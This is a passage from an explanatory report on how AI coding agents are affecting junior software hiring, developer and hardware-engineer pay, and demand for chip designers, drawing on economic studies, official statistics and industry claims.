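| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 | More and less exposed occupations | Employment 19% below that of less exposed peers | No comparable gap |
| Raymond and Dillon | Interns, trainees and early-career staff | Firms before and after a contract review | Junior software engineering hires down about 40% at firms led to adopt | No clear change |
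| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior positions | Firms that do and don't hire AI integrators | Employment falls sharply | Largely unchanged |

All three studies find that the losses fall on beginners, and the first two trace them to reduced hiring, with no increase in separations. The sizes of the losses aren't comparable, because a 40% cut in hiring takes years to produce a 19% gap in employment and the studies define beginners differently. The junior software engineers in Raymond and Dillon's study had finished their degrees an average of 4.8 years earlier, so many were older than 25.

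Hosseini and Lichtinger's method assumes that firms adopting AI are otherwise similar to those that aren't, and Raymond and Dillon's data show how misleading that assumption can be. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may have been changing in many other ways. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger found that hiring fell most for graduates of middle-ranking universities and didn't fall for those from the top and the bottom. This doesn't fit easily with the simple idea that AI replaces the least skilled beginners. One possible reason is that firms still want the most promising graduates and the cheapest ones.

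Remote work may also be a cause, because people who work from home learn less from their colleagues. SIEPR cites new evidence that hiring in remote-friendly occupations shifted towards experienced workers after the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, the gap for the most exposed young workers fell only from 18 points to 15. However, a study using online profiles and job advertisements found that remote work explained much more.

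### Why beginners lose although AI helps them most

In most trials, beginners gained more from AI than experienced workers did. In a large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% overall and by 30% among novices, according to SIEPR. These trials measure how quickly beginners finish the tasks they are given. They can't show whether employers would still give them those tasks, so the larger gains may not lead firms to hire more beginners.

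In the labour identity, juniors' share of the tasks can fall even as each junior gets faster. Suppose a senior developer at a bank wants a new filter on a report. Explaining it to a junior takes half an hour, the junior works on it for two days, and the senior then spends an hour checking the result. With an agent, the senior spends a quarter of an hour on the instructions and an hour and a quarter on checking, and the agent does the rest in minutes. The senior spends an hour and a half either way, but the bank no longer needs the junior's two days. Even if a tool helped the junior finish in one day, which would be a great success in a trial, the bank would still prefer the agent.

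Raymond and Dillon think the main difference between junior and senior developers is the kind of work they do. Juniors in coding-heavy roles mostly do separate tasks that someone else can easily describe, hand over and check. Seniors combine coding with designing systems, judging what the business needs and answering to other teams, so their coding is harder to separate from the rest of the job. AI may still change seniors' work a great deal. They may spend the time it saves them on tasks they used to delegate, or on reviewing AI's code, which would leave the number of seniors about the same.

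Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a related explanation. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from books, such as the rules of a programming language. Tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which part of a bank's old system will break if somebody changes it, comes from practice. Language models should replace codified knowledge more easily because they learn from text, and recent graduates have little tacit knowledge.

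To test this, the economists rated how much occupations rely on codified and tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The theory is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it because the result for young workers disappears after adjusting for the share of graduates.

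Experience may also help people judge AI's advice. SIEPR describes a study in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI assistant. Weaker entrepreneurs followed generic advice that didn't suit their business and earned less than those without the assistant, while stronger ones chose the suggestions that suited theirs. If software is similar, AI helps beginners most on tasks where somebody else has already decided what a good answer looks like.

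A slump would have hurt beginners even without AI. Firms have been hiring and dismissing few people, which protects those who already have jobs but makes it harder for others to find their first.

### How routine work pays for training

A firm that teaches a developer general skills risks losing the developer to another firm that can use them. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that workers therefore tend to pay for general training, usually by accepting lower wages than their work is worth. In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo apply this idea to apprenticeships, in which novices do routine work in exchange for training. AI can now do much of that work.

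Suppose a junior developer costs a firm $130,000 in the first year, including benefits, and seniors spend time worth $40,000 on teaching and checking. If the junior does routine work that would otherwise have cost $150,000, the firm loses $20,000 that year. If the junior is then worth $40,000 a year more than they cost, the firm recovers that loss in six months. But if an agent can do the same routine work for $20,000, the first-year loss rises to $150,000 and takes almost four more years to recover. Another employer could offer the developer a better salary long before then. Much lower starting pay would reduce the firm's loss, but few graduates could afford to live on it.

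AI can also make training more worthwhile by letting each expert direct more work, which makes experts more valuable. If agents make a trained developer worth $100,000 a year more than the developer costs, the firm in the example recovers its $150,000 in a year and a half. Whether firms keep training people therefore depends on whether AI raises the value of expertise by more than it cuts the value of beginners' work. Raymond and Dillon's results suggest that the fall in the value of beginners' work has mattered more so far, but the results cover only the early tools.

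An employer can also protect its investment in training by teaching slowly. In an earlier paper, *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017), Garicano and Rayo showed that an expert has reason to pass on knowledge bit by bit, so that the apprentice stays to learn the rest. AI might weaken the apprentice's reason to stay, because apprentices can ask a model instead of waiting for the expert. Employers would then have even less reason to train people, although learning would be easier.

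### What employers want from developers now

Employers have changed which kinds of jobs they advertise, as well as how many. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, across all occupations. They used a language model to list the tasks in each one and judge which AI could speed up substantially. From the autumn of 2023, such tasks made up a smaller share of advertised jobs. About 52% of the decline came from firms advertising a different mix of jobs, and 39% from firms changing the tasks within the same kind of job. Firms mainly changed the mix of senior jobs, but they changed both the mix and the tasks of junior jobs.

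The same study found that job advertisements for senior roles contain more tasks that AI can speed up than those for junior roles. If exposure to AI alone decided who loses, seniors should have done worse than juniors. They did not, which supports the idea that losses depend on whether a firm can separate the exposed tasks from the rest of the job.

Raymond and Dillon found that firms hired about as many people for experienced software engineering jobs as before, but the new hires had finished their degrees 1.3 years earlier on average, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hiring from outside fell 13%, while the number of jobs that firms filled with their own people didn't change significantly. General competition for jobs can't easily explain this, because the comparison firms were hiring in the same market. Firms that use AI seem to want people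 who already know how to judge code, and preferably know the firm's systems too.

Juniors' work has probably changed, though their qualifications haven't. If agents write the routine code, juniors have to describe tasks, read the results and find the faults much earlier in their careers. This is a problem because people used to learn what good code looks like by writing a lot of it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, and they weren't significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. The study was small and covered a single session, so it can't show the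 long-term effect on these developers' skills. It suggests that a junior can deliver working software while learning less from the work, and that firms may have to set aside time for learning that used to happen on its own.

### Graduates and students

SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent American graduates in all subjects reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Unemployment has also risen among workers less exposed to automation, so a weaker economy probably explains a good part of the increase.

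Computing graduates already had higher unemployment than most other graduates before AI could do much of their work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in early 2025 that the unemployment rate for recent graduates was 6.1% in computer science and 7.5% in computer engineering, among the highest of any subject. The figures came from a survey in 2023, when companies were cutting back after the boom and few had coding assistants. Young people's prospects have since worsened in occupations exposed to AI generally. ADP Research found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell 4.3% in the year to June 2026.

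Students have noticed that firms are hiring fewer beginners. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of responding university departments reported a fall in undergraduate computing enrolment. This will ease competition for junior jobs, but only slowly, because students who chose another subject in 2025 would mostly have graduated in 2029. Nobody knows what the job market will be like then. American students also turned away from computer science in the 1980s, and the number of programmers and developers doubled in the following decade.

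### Firms that still hire beginners

Some employers have decided to hire more beginners. IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expect AI to take over. It had rewritten the job descriptions so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, argued that firms that stop hiring beginners will later run short of mid-career staff and have to recruit them from competitors at a higher price. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in August 2025 that juniors are cheap, adopt AI tools readily and will be the experts in ten years.

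Both companies sell AI services and have an interest in telling customers that AI won't harm their workforce, so these statements are weak evidence of how firms in general behave. But the companies' reasoning fits Garicano and Rayo's theory quite well. A large firm with many different jobs can keep more of the people it trains than a small one, so it has more reason to pay for their training.

Raymond and Dillon's estimates of junior hiring after a review are all positive, though imprecise, in infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineering, where coding is a smaller part of the job. Firms that use AI may therefore be moving beginners towards running and protecting systems. If so, a young developer willing to start there has a better chance than the figures for software engineering suggest.

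SIEPR also cites a study in which total employment at firms that bought AI grew 10% over the following two years, driven by those that spent the most. But firms that adopt AI often grow faster to begin with, and the figure doesn't separate beginners from other staff.

### Will there be too few experts?

Senior developers start as juniors, so hiring fewer juniors now could eventually limit the supply of seniors, a possibility that Raymond and Dillon raise. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because competitors could hire the people it paid to train.

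Suppose an industry has 1,000 seniors. Each year 40 of them retire or leave, and 40 juniors take their places. Juniors need five years to become seniors. If firms cut junior hiring by 40%, to 24 a year, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for five years, then falls by 16 a year. Ten years after the cut, the industry has 920 seniors, 8% fewer than before. Even if firms then return to hiring 40 juniors a year, the number of seniors keeps falling for another five years.

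Some of the applicants rejected by large firms that use Copilot will start at smaller firms or in other technical jobs and can still become senior developers, so a 40% cut in hiring at those large firms doesn't mean a 40% cut everywhere. The young Germans whom factories didn't hire after robots arrived also found other ways into work. Finding another way in may be harder in software, since research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer, more senior people.

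The number of people who make software in the United States also grew by about half between 2010 and 2019, and firms hired heavily again in 2021. Many of those people are only now becoming senior, so the supply of experienced developers should keep growing for some years even if few beginners join them.

If senior engineers become scarce, their pay should rise, which would encourage firms to train people and encourage students to study computing. But pay will rise only once the shortage has begun, and a degree followed by five years of work takes most of a decade. This delay could create a cycle in which firms and students overreact in both directions, as they seem to have done after the 2021 boom.

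The shortage argument also depends on firms still needing as many senior developers in the 2030s. Agents that can run a whole project could take over some senior work before the juniors who were never hired would have become seniors. Firms that stop training people are in effect betting on this. If they are wrong, they will have to compete for a limited number of experts, who will be able to demand much higher pay.

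## What is happening to engineers' pay?

Senior developers' pay should rise if they become scarce and fall if AI makes their skills common, but neither has clearly happened yet. After inflation, the median American software developer earned about 3% less in May 2025 than three years earlier, while the median hardware engineer earned about 11% more. One large study finds that starting pay has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, but payroll records don't show this. Both kinds of data largely miss shares and bonuses, which can make up a large part of the best-paid engineers' income.

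### Which tasks AI takes over

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes from a worker, as well as how many. Most theories of automation focus on the number. If the machine takes a job's easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and those who can earn more. If it takes the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls but employment grows.

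Between 1980 and 2018, software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the harder problems. Their average hourly pay rose 39% after inflation, from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, software took over tracking stock and working out prices for inventory clerks, which left them mostly counting and stocking. Their pay fell 13%, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

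Autor and Thompson then compared the official task lists for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They treated a task as expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations that lost easy tasks or gained expert ones. Separately, occupations whose total number of tasks fell also shrank, but their pay didn't fall. The study can't fully separate the effects of scarce skills and weak demand. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks because firms needed no more accounting, rather than because few people could still do the job.

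Suppose a bank pays its developers what their work is worth, and each spends 20 hours a week on design and 20 on routine work. Routine work is worth $50 an hour whoever does it. Design is worth $120 an hour from a strong designer and $60 from a weak one, so their weeks are worth $3,400 and $2,200. If AI takes over the routine work and both spend all 40 hours on design, the strong designer's week is worth $4,800 (41% more) and the weak designer's $2,400 (9% more), which gives the bank much more reason to prefer strong designers.

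If AI takes over design judgement instead and leaves only routine work, both weeks are worth $2,000 each. The strong designer loses 41% and has to compete with many more people. The example assumes that an hour of design keeps its value when developers do twice as much of it, which requires demand for software to be elastic.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect senior software engineers' pay to rise as AI takes over routine code, which is an easy task for them. Starting pay should fall because writing working code is the expert part of a junior's job. They also think junior employment could grow as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills join the field. So far this has not happened, and firms have hired fewer juniors.

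The effect on pay can also reverse as automation spreads. Autor and Thompson suggest that Amazon's software first automated the parts of warehouse work that required thinking, and that its robots may now take over the simple physical tasks, leaving fewer but better-paid technical jobs. Developers' pay could move in the opposite order, rising while AI writes routine code and falling once AI can design systems well.

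People with the same job title may also fare differently. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) model workers with different mixes of skills. When AI takes over a task, a worker gains or loses depending on how good they are at the remaining tasks. Freund and Mann estimate that moderate exposure to AI raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it, and that social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less. If so, an excellent coder who is bad with clients is more at risk of losing pay than an average coder who is good with them.

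### Why hiring can change before pay

Firms rarely cut the salaries of people they already employ, because cuts damage morale and the best people can leave. A firm that needs less work from developers will usually hire fewer people first. It can then offer new hires less, or freeze salaries while prices rise. At 3% inflation, a three-year freeze reduces a salary's purchasing power by more than 8%.

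Lower starting pay reduces average pay only gradually. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study hired the equivalent of about a quarter of their technical staff each year. If such a firm paid new hires 10% less and changed nothing else, its average pay would be less than 3% lower after a year.

A fall in junior hiring also raises average pay, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a team has 40 juniors on $100,000 and 60 seniors on $180,000, so the average is $148,000. If the number of juniors drops to 24, the average rises 6%, to about $157,000. So the most useful evidence is what firms offer new hires for similar jobs.

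### Salaries since 2022

The table shows the median pay that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each year from a survey of employers, converted into May 2025 dollars using the consumer price index. Engineers' pay is rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, and pay for all workers to the nearest hundred.

| Median yearly pay, in May 2025 dollars | May 2022 | May 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
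| Software developers | $140,000 | $140,000 | $136,000 | $136,000 |
| Computer hardware engineers | $146,000 | $146,000 | $159,000 | $162,000 |
| All workers | $50,900 | $50,800 | $50,700 | $51,000 |

Developers' pay fell by about 3% between 2023 and 2024 and has since matched inflation, while median pay for all workers hardly changed. Because there are now fewer young developers, who tend to earn less, pay for the same job may have fallen somewhat more than these figures show. But a drop of a few per cent, soon after a hiring boom had pushed salaries up, is weak evidence that AI has reduced pay.

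Crane and Soto looked at the average wages of coders, a broader group, and found no break in the trend in 2022. They conclude that AI has mainly affected the number of coders rather than their pay, though they warn that a growing share of experienced workers could hide a fall in wages.

In ADP payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in the growth of base pay by age or exposure to AI, even though young workers' employment diverged sharply. But after ChatGPT's release, the pay of software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the gap later narrowed. This may only mean that firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors.

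To reduce this problem, they also looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Among young new hires, starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure, and among older ones it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. This fits poorly with the idea that salaries adjust slowly, because starting pay should have fallen first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that gains from automating easy tasks and losses from automating expert ones may be cancelling each other out.

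### Evidence that starting pay has fallen

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, reach a different conclusion. They studied industries that rely on office work, such as information, finance and professional services, and compared occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th, before and after ChatGPT's release.

In official data, median pay in the highly exposed occupations was 4.9% lower in 2025 than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. The gap was 6.7% in 2024, so it isn't growing steadily. In records from the data company Revelio, the gap by mid-2026 was 8.7% for advertised pay and 10.8% for starting pay. Employment showed no clear change.

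Starting pay fell most in junior positions, where it was 7.5% lower by 2026, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions and 1.8% for senior ones. The senior decline could be due to chance. Junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as younger ones, so the decline seems to depend on the position rather than the worker's age. All three declines are smaller than the overall 10.8%, so part of the overall decline may come from a changing mix of positions, although the estimates also weight the data differently.

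The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Azar and colleagues weighted the official data to make high- and low-exposure occupations more comparable, and without those weights the average effect is only about a quarter as large. Revelio partly estimates starting pay from job advertisements, pay that people report online, visa applications and a household survey. Advertised pay doesn't need to be estimated, but California and Washington began requiring many employers to state pay in advertisements in January 2023, which may have changed which jobs show it. ADP records what firms actually paid, so it deserves more weight on starting pay, but its sample covers all industries, which may hide a fall in starting pay for office work.

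These are the closest figures to pay offers for graduates, and they conflict. Neither study separately reports what firms offer new software graduates. Starting pay has probably grown a little more slowly in exposed jobs than in others, but a fall of 10% or more for graduate developers seems unlikely.

A second result from Azar and colleagues may help explain why pay could fall without layoffs. Many people get a raise by moving to another employer, or by showing their boss an offer from one. Compared with the least exposed jobs, the share of workers in the most exposed jobs who moved straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. These workers were no more likely to end up out of work, but they became less likely to leave when their pay was low, which lets firms offer smaller raises. A general slump in hiring would have similar effects,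 though the study compares jobs within the same firm, which should remove part of its influence.

Evidence from other countries fits the theory more directly. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) summarises research by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey on hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertised pay rose in jobs where AI could take over routine tasks and fell in jobs where it could take over specialised ones, which the researchers say include junior software engineering. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes the same research more cautiously, reporting only that pay in the second group didn't rise.

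### Shares, bonuses and AI skills

Large technology companies pay many engineers partly in shares. Suppose an engineer earns a $180,000 salary and receives shares worth $100,000 a year. If the company halves its share grants, the engineer's income falls 18%. If the share price doubles instead, the engineer's income rises 36%. The salary stays the same in both cases, so payroll data on base pay do not reflect either change. The official survey also excludes shares.

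Official figures measure salary, not total pay. The median salary at software publishers, which include some of the best-known technology companies, was $164,550 in May 2025, against $132,050 at contractors, which employ far more developers. Salary is probably a good guide to total pay for most developers, but these figures can't show whether total pay is rising faster for the highest earners.

The gap between high and low developer salaries has narrowed slightly. Between May 2023 and May 2025, the 10th-percentile salary rose from about $77,000 to $82,000, and the 90th-percentile salary rose from about $209,000 to $215,000. Prices rose almost 6%, so after inflation the lower figure rose slightly and the higher one fell. A drop in junior hiring would produce this pattern even if nobody's pay changed relative to anybody else's.

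The evidence for a widening pay gap comes mostly from AI specialists. PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, reports in its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) that advertisements for jobs needing advanced skills such as machine learning rose 68.9% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 8.6% for all jobs. PwC put the average pay premium for AI skills at roughly 62%, according to Particle.news' *PwC Finds AI Is Creating a Two‑Track Global Job Market* (2026).

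Azar and colleagues found a much smaller premium than PwC did. Workers who listed generative AI skills on their professional profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than others in the same occupation, firm and city. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of AI companies paying everyone more, which is partly why a machine-learning researcher at an AI company earns more than a developer at an insurer. Azar and colleagues' figure also includes people who only say they can use the tools, whereas PwC's specialists may build them.

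For an ordinary developer who learns to work with agents, 8% to 9% is the better estimate of the pay premium. Even that may overstate the value of the skill, because people who list it may be better at their jobs in other ways. The premium also may not last once most applicants have the skill, and nearly half of American software postings already mention AI. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell in the groups of jobs where AI skills became more common, even though people with those skills earned more.

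German evidence suggests that deep knowledge of a field matters more for pay than AI skills alone. In *AI in Demand*, Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025) linked job vacancies to workers' official records from 2017 to 2023. When local employers wanted more AI skills, average earnings changed little, but experts' earnings rose and non-experts' often fell. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of today's coding tools.

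### Hardware engineers

In 2000, hardware engineers' median weekly pay was $968, compared with $1,081 for software developers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By May 2025, hardware engineers earned 19% more than software developers.

Much of the recent gain came in a single year. Before adjusting for inflation, the bureau's estimate of the median rose 12%, from about $138,000 in May 2023 to $155,020 in May 2024, and another 4% by May 2025. The occupation has fewer than 80,000 jobs, so a change in which employers answer the survey can move the median noticeably. The size of the 2024 jump is therefore less certain than the upward trend.

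Levels.fyi, a site where technology workers report their pay, found a much larger rise of 15% in 2025, according to IT Brew's *Hardware engineers got a pay bump in 2025* (2026). The site's figures lean towards large technology companies and count shares as pay, so a rising share price can look like a pay rise. Zuhayeer Musa, co-founder of Levels.fyi, attributes the increase to demand for the chips and data centres that run AI.

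That explanation is plausible and differs from Autor and Thompson's. Hardware engineers' pay could rise because customers want more of the hardware they design, even if AI tools haven't changed the engineers' work. Their pay is therefore a poor test of how automation affects engineers. It does show that the AI boom can raise pay in one engineering occupation while pay falls behind in another whose work AI can do more easily.

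### Which prediction fits so far

So far, developers most closely match Autor and Thompson's separate result for occupations that simply lost tasks, which shrank relative to others without a fall in pay. The number of developers has grown more slowly than before, as the accounting-clerk case predicts, but their median pay hasn't risen. Some evidence shows lower starting pay, as in the inventory-clerk case, but beginners are finding fewer openings rather than more. Weaker demand for developers would produce roughly the same pattern while salaries are slow to adjust.

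A larger fall in pay could still come, because people need years to move into a better-paid occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger modelled this using estimates of how long workers need to retrain for each occupation and how much AI shortens that time. In their model, about 80% of the long-run effect on pay arrives within nine years. If the same share of the remaining effect arrives each year, about 40% arrives within three years and 16% within one.

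It is unclear when the effect began. If it began with ChatGPT's release, nearly half of it should already be visible in 2026. If it began with the spread of agents in 2025, most of it is still to come, and easier entry could keep pushing developers' pay down well into the 2030s. The nine-year figure is only a rough guide because it depends on retraining times that a language model estimated. The economic model also assumes that no new kinds of work appear.

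In the simpler version of their model, easier entry lowers pay while productivity gains raise it, and the net effect differs by occupation. Workers in well-paid occupations just below the top become much more productive but also face many new competitors. At the very top, few people are close to qualifying even with AI's help, so pay rises sharply. If that is right, specialists in the hardest kinds of engineering could keep gaining while ordinary developers' pay stagnates, and median pay would show only the stagnation.

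## Is AI changing the demand for chip designers?

AI creates work for chip designers because people need more chips to run it, but AI agents can now do part of that work. So far AI has probably increased the demand for designers overall. Hardware engineers' pay has risen faster than prices, and some companies that used to buy all their chips now design their own. But no study appears to have isolated AI's effect on the number of chip designers. The evidence consists of engineering results, many from companies that sell the tools, and the opinions of people in the industry.

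### Searching for better layouts

Chip companies began using AI before language models could write useful code. The programs that place gates and route wires have many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells, and engineers used to choose them by trial and error. In 2018, Synopsys released DSO.ai, which uses machine learning to choose the next settings to try, according to the company's *Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained*. Its rival Cadence says its own earlier AI tools contributed to more than 1,000 tape-outs (finished designs sent to the factory), as Benson (2026) reports in *Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification*.

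Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has used this kind of search to automate a whole task. For each new manufacturing process, the company has to redraw the 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells in its library. That used to take eight engineers about ten months. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says a program now does it overnight on a single graphics processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. PC Gamer identifies the program as NVCell and quotes Dally saying that it uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

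NVCell does in one night what took 80 person-months, but that work is a small part of designing a chip. A leading-edge chip takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from Verkor, a company that builds chip-design agents. A team of 300 working for two years would put in 7,200 person-months, and NVCell would save about 1% of that. It saves less per chip if several chips use the same library.

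### Writing and rewriting circuits

Language models write RTL code much as they write software, but they have been trained on far less of it. Companies keep their designs secret, and hardware code makes up less than 0.1% of public code, according to *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026). The review cites a study in which 44% of the AI-written designs that had passed their tests failed a stricter mathematical check. In another study, working AI-written designs took up 11% to 38% more area than designs optimised by engineers. The best systems got over 95% of small exercises right, but no more than 34% of tasks closer to a chip company's daily work, such as writing tests.

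Newer systems have probably surpassed some of these results. Youngman and colleagues cite a report of complete failure on designs longer than about 3,500 lines, while Krishna and colleagues say their agent has no particular trouble with millions of lines.

The best evidence that AI can improve professional chip designs comes from AMD. In November 2026, OpenAI published results from work on its own chip and on AMD's. Its models rewrote parts of the RTL code for AMD's flagship graphics chip and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, according to Ferreira (2026) in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*.

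The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) that AMD's engineers had already spent years optimising these circuits. Synopsys tools checked that the rewritten circuits still behaved the same way, and AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture. The gains on its next flagship processor were in single digits. The 14% figure for the graphics chip is the best result and combines three measures, so the chip won't be 14% faster. OpenAI hasn't published the separate results for each measure.

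OpenAI says the work compressed about a year of optimisation into less than five months. AMD got a better chip, but nothing in the results suggests that the company needed fewer engineers. The task also suits AI because, as with the Bun rewrite, a program can check the new version against the old one.

### Testing circuits and running whole projects

Checking a new design is harder because someone must first decide what the chip should do. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), language models can turn a written specification into testbenches, which feed inputs to a simulated circuit and check the outputs. The models can also write assertions, which are rules that must always hold, such as "two devices never write to the same memory address at once". Ordinary simulators and proof tools still determine whether the design passes. But if a model misreads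 the specification and bases both the circuit and the tests on that misreading, the tests will pass even though the chip is wrong.

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also uses AI for verification, but that AI can't yet do all of it. Dally called verification the "long pole", the stage that delays the rest.

Suppliers now sell agents that combine these steps. Cadence's ChipStack, launched in February 2026, writes RTL and testbenches from a specification, runs the tests, looks for the cause of failures and tries to fix them. Cadence (2026) advertises up to ten times the productivity. In June it added what it calls a fully autonomous virtual engineer, according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). Burke reports that Synopsys claims its verification agent reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster.

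Vendors' figures of "up to" tenfold gains describe the best case. Even if a tenfold gain were typical, it would apply only to some tasks. If writing RTL and tests takes 30% of a team's hours, doing that work ten times faster would let the team produce only 37% more.

Verkor's experiments are more informative because its papers include the instructions and describe the failures. In the first experiment, the agent received a 219-word brief for a simple processor and worked for 12 hours without help. It wrote the design, tested each part, compared the whole processor with a trusted simulator and produced a layout. The processor ran at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz in the brief, and was about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Some of the agent's mistakes reflected its training in software. At one point it reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster,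 as if RTL were a list of steps.

That was in December 2025. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes what a rebuilt version did with models released in April 2026. The team asked the agent for a circuit to run a new Google method for compressing an AI model's working memory, and gave it Google's papers, some existing software and about a page of instructions. In 80 hours it designed a circuit with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The agent also found and repaired an error in one of its own units. Because it had too few computers, it tested the full AI model only on very short texts, and nobody has manufactured the design.

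When an AI agent designed one processor, verification and getting signals to arrive on time used up most of its computing budget, as they do most of a human team's effort, and the main bottleneck was people reviewing the results. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals for another processor, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. Expensive models planned and reviewed the work, and a cheaper one did most of the implementation. This closely resembles the division between senior and junior engineers, except that models filled both roles and a person supervised them.

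### More companies designing chips

Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI had a team of about 20 chip engineers, some of whom had worked on Google's AI chips. In June 2026 OpenAI began testing its first chip, Jalapeño, which runs AI models for users. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom, an established chip company, supplied expertise in areas such as connectivity. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes OpenAI as joining other leading AI companies that want more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia.

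OpenAI (2026) says its chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. It credits its own models, Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speed came from AI. The nine months may also leave out earlier planning, since the team had existed since at least 2024.

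Each company that starts designing chips needs experienced people, and often hires them from competitors. The number of jobs is modest, though. If ten more companies each built a team of 300, they would add 3,000 jobs, equal to about 4% of the computer hardware engineers in the United States.

Cheaper design could encourage many more companies to develop their own chips. Suppose a company would save $5,000 on each chip by using its own design instead of buying Nvidia's. If development costs $400 million, roughly what Krishna and colleagues quote for a leading-edge chip, the company needs to use 80,000 chips to break even. If AI halves the development cost, it needs only 40,000. But if the saving comes from halving the labour in each design, the number of designs has to double to keep the same number of designers employed.

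The same arithmetic applies to Verkor's forecast. Krishna and colleagues expect that a team of 100 or more will be able to explore many designs at once, and that even the most complex chips will take three to six months. A chip that now takes 100 people two years requires 2,400 person-months of work. If ten people could finish it in four and a half months, it would require 45, and companies would have to pay for more than 50 times as many designs to keep the same number of designers employed. Some of the additional designs could be prototypes that are never manufactured. Still, a 50-fold increase seems unlikely for leading-edge chips, because each needs its own set of masks, which costs over $30 million for the newest process.

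### The shortage of engineers

In Semiconductor Engineering's *How AI Will Impact Chip Design And Designers*, Chuck Alpert of Cadence says of the shortage of engineers, "We've had one forever." He expects better tools to lead to more work, and doesn't expect any engineer to lose a job because of them for at least ten years. A shortage that lasts for decades probably means that companies want more engineers than they can hire at the salaries they offer. Tool suppliers also have a reason to emphasise the shortage. Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026) reports that Cadence presented ChipStack as a way to cope with the lack of skilled labour.

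The rise in hardware engineers' pay supports the idea that good designers are scarce, but the high unemployment among recent computer engineering graduates in 2023 doesn't. Both make sense if companies are short of people who have already taken chips to production and are much less interested in hiring people who haven't.

Workforce forecasts are of little use for estimating demand for chip designers because they mostly cover factories. Morales (2026) reports in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* that American chipmakers could be short of up to 157,000 engineers and technicians by 2030, and that only about 3% of engineering graduates go into the industry. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast a 2030 shortfall of 67,000, though the two forecasts may not count the same jobs.

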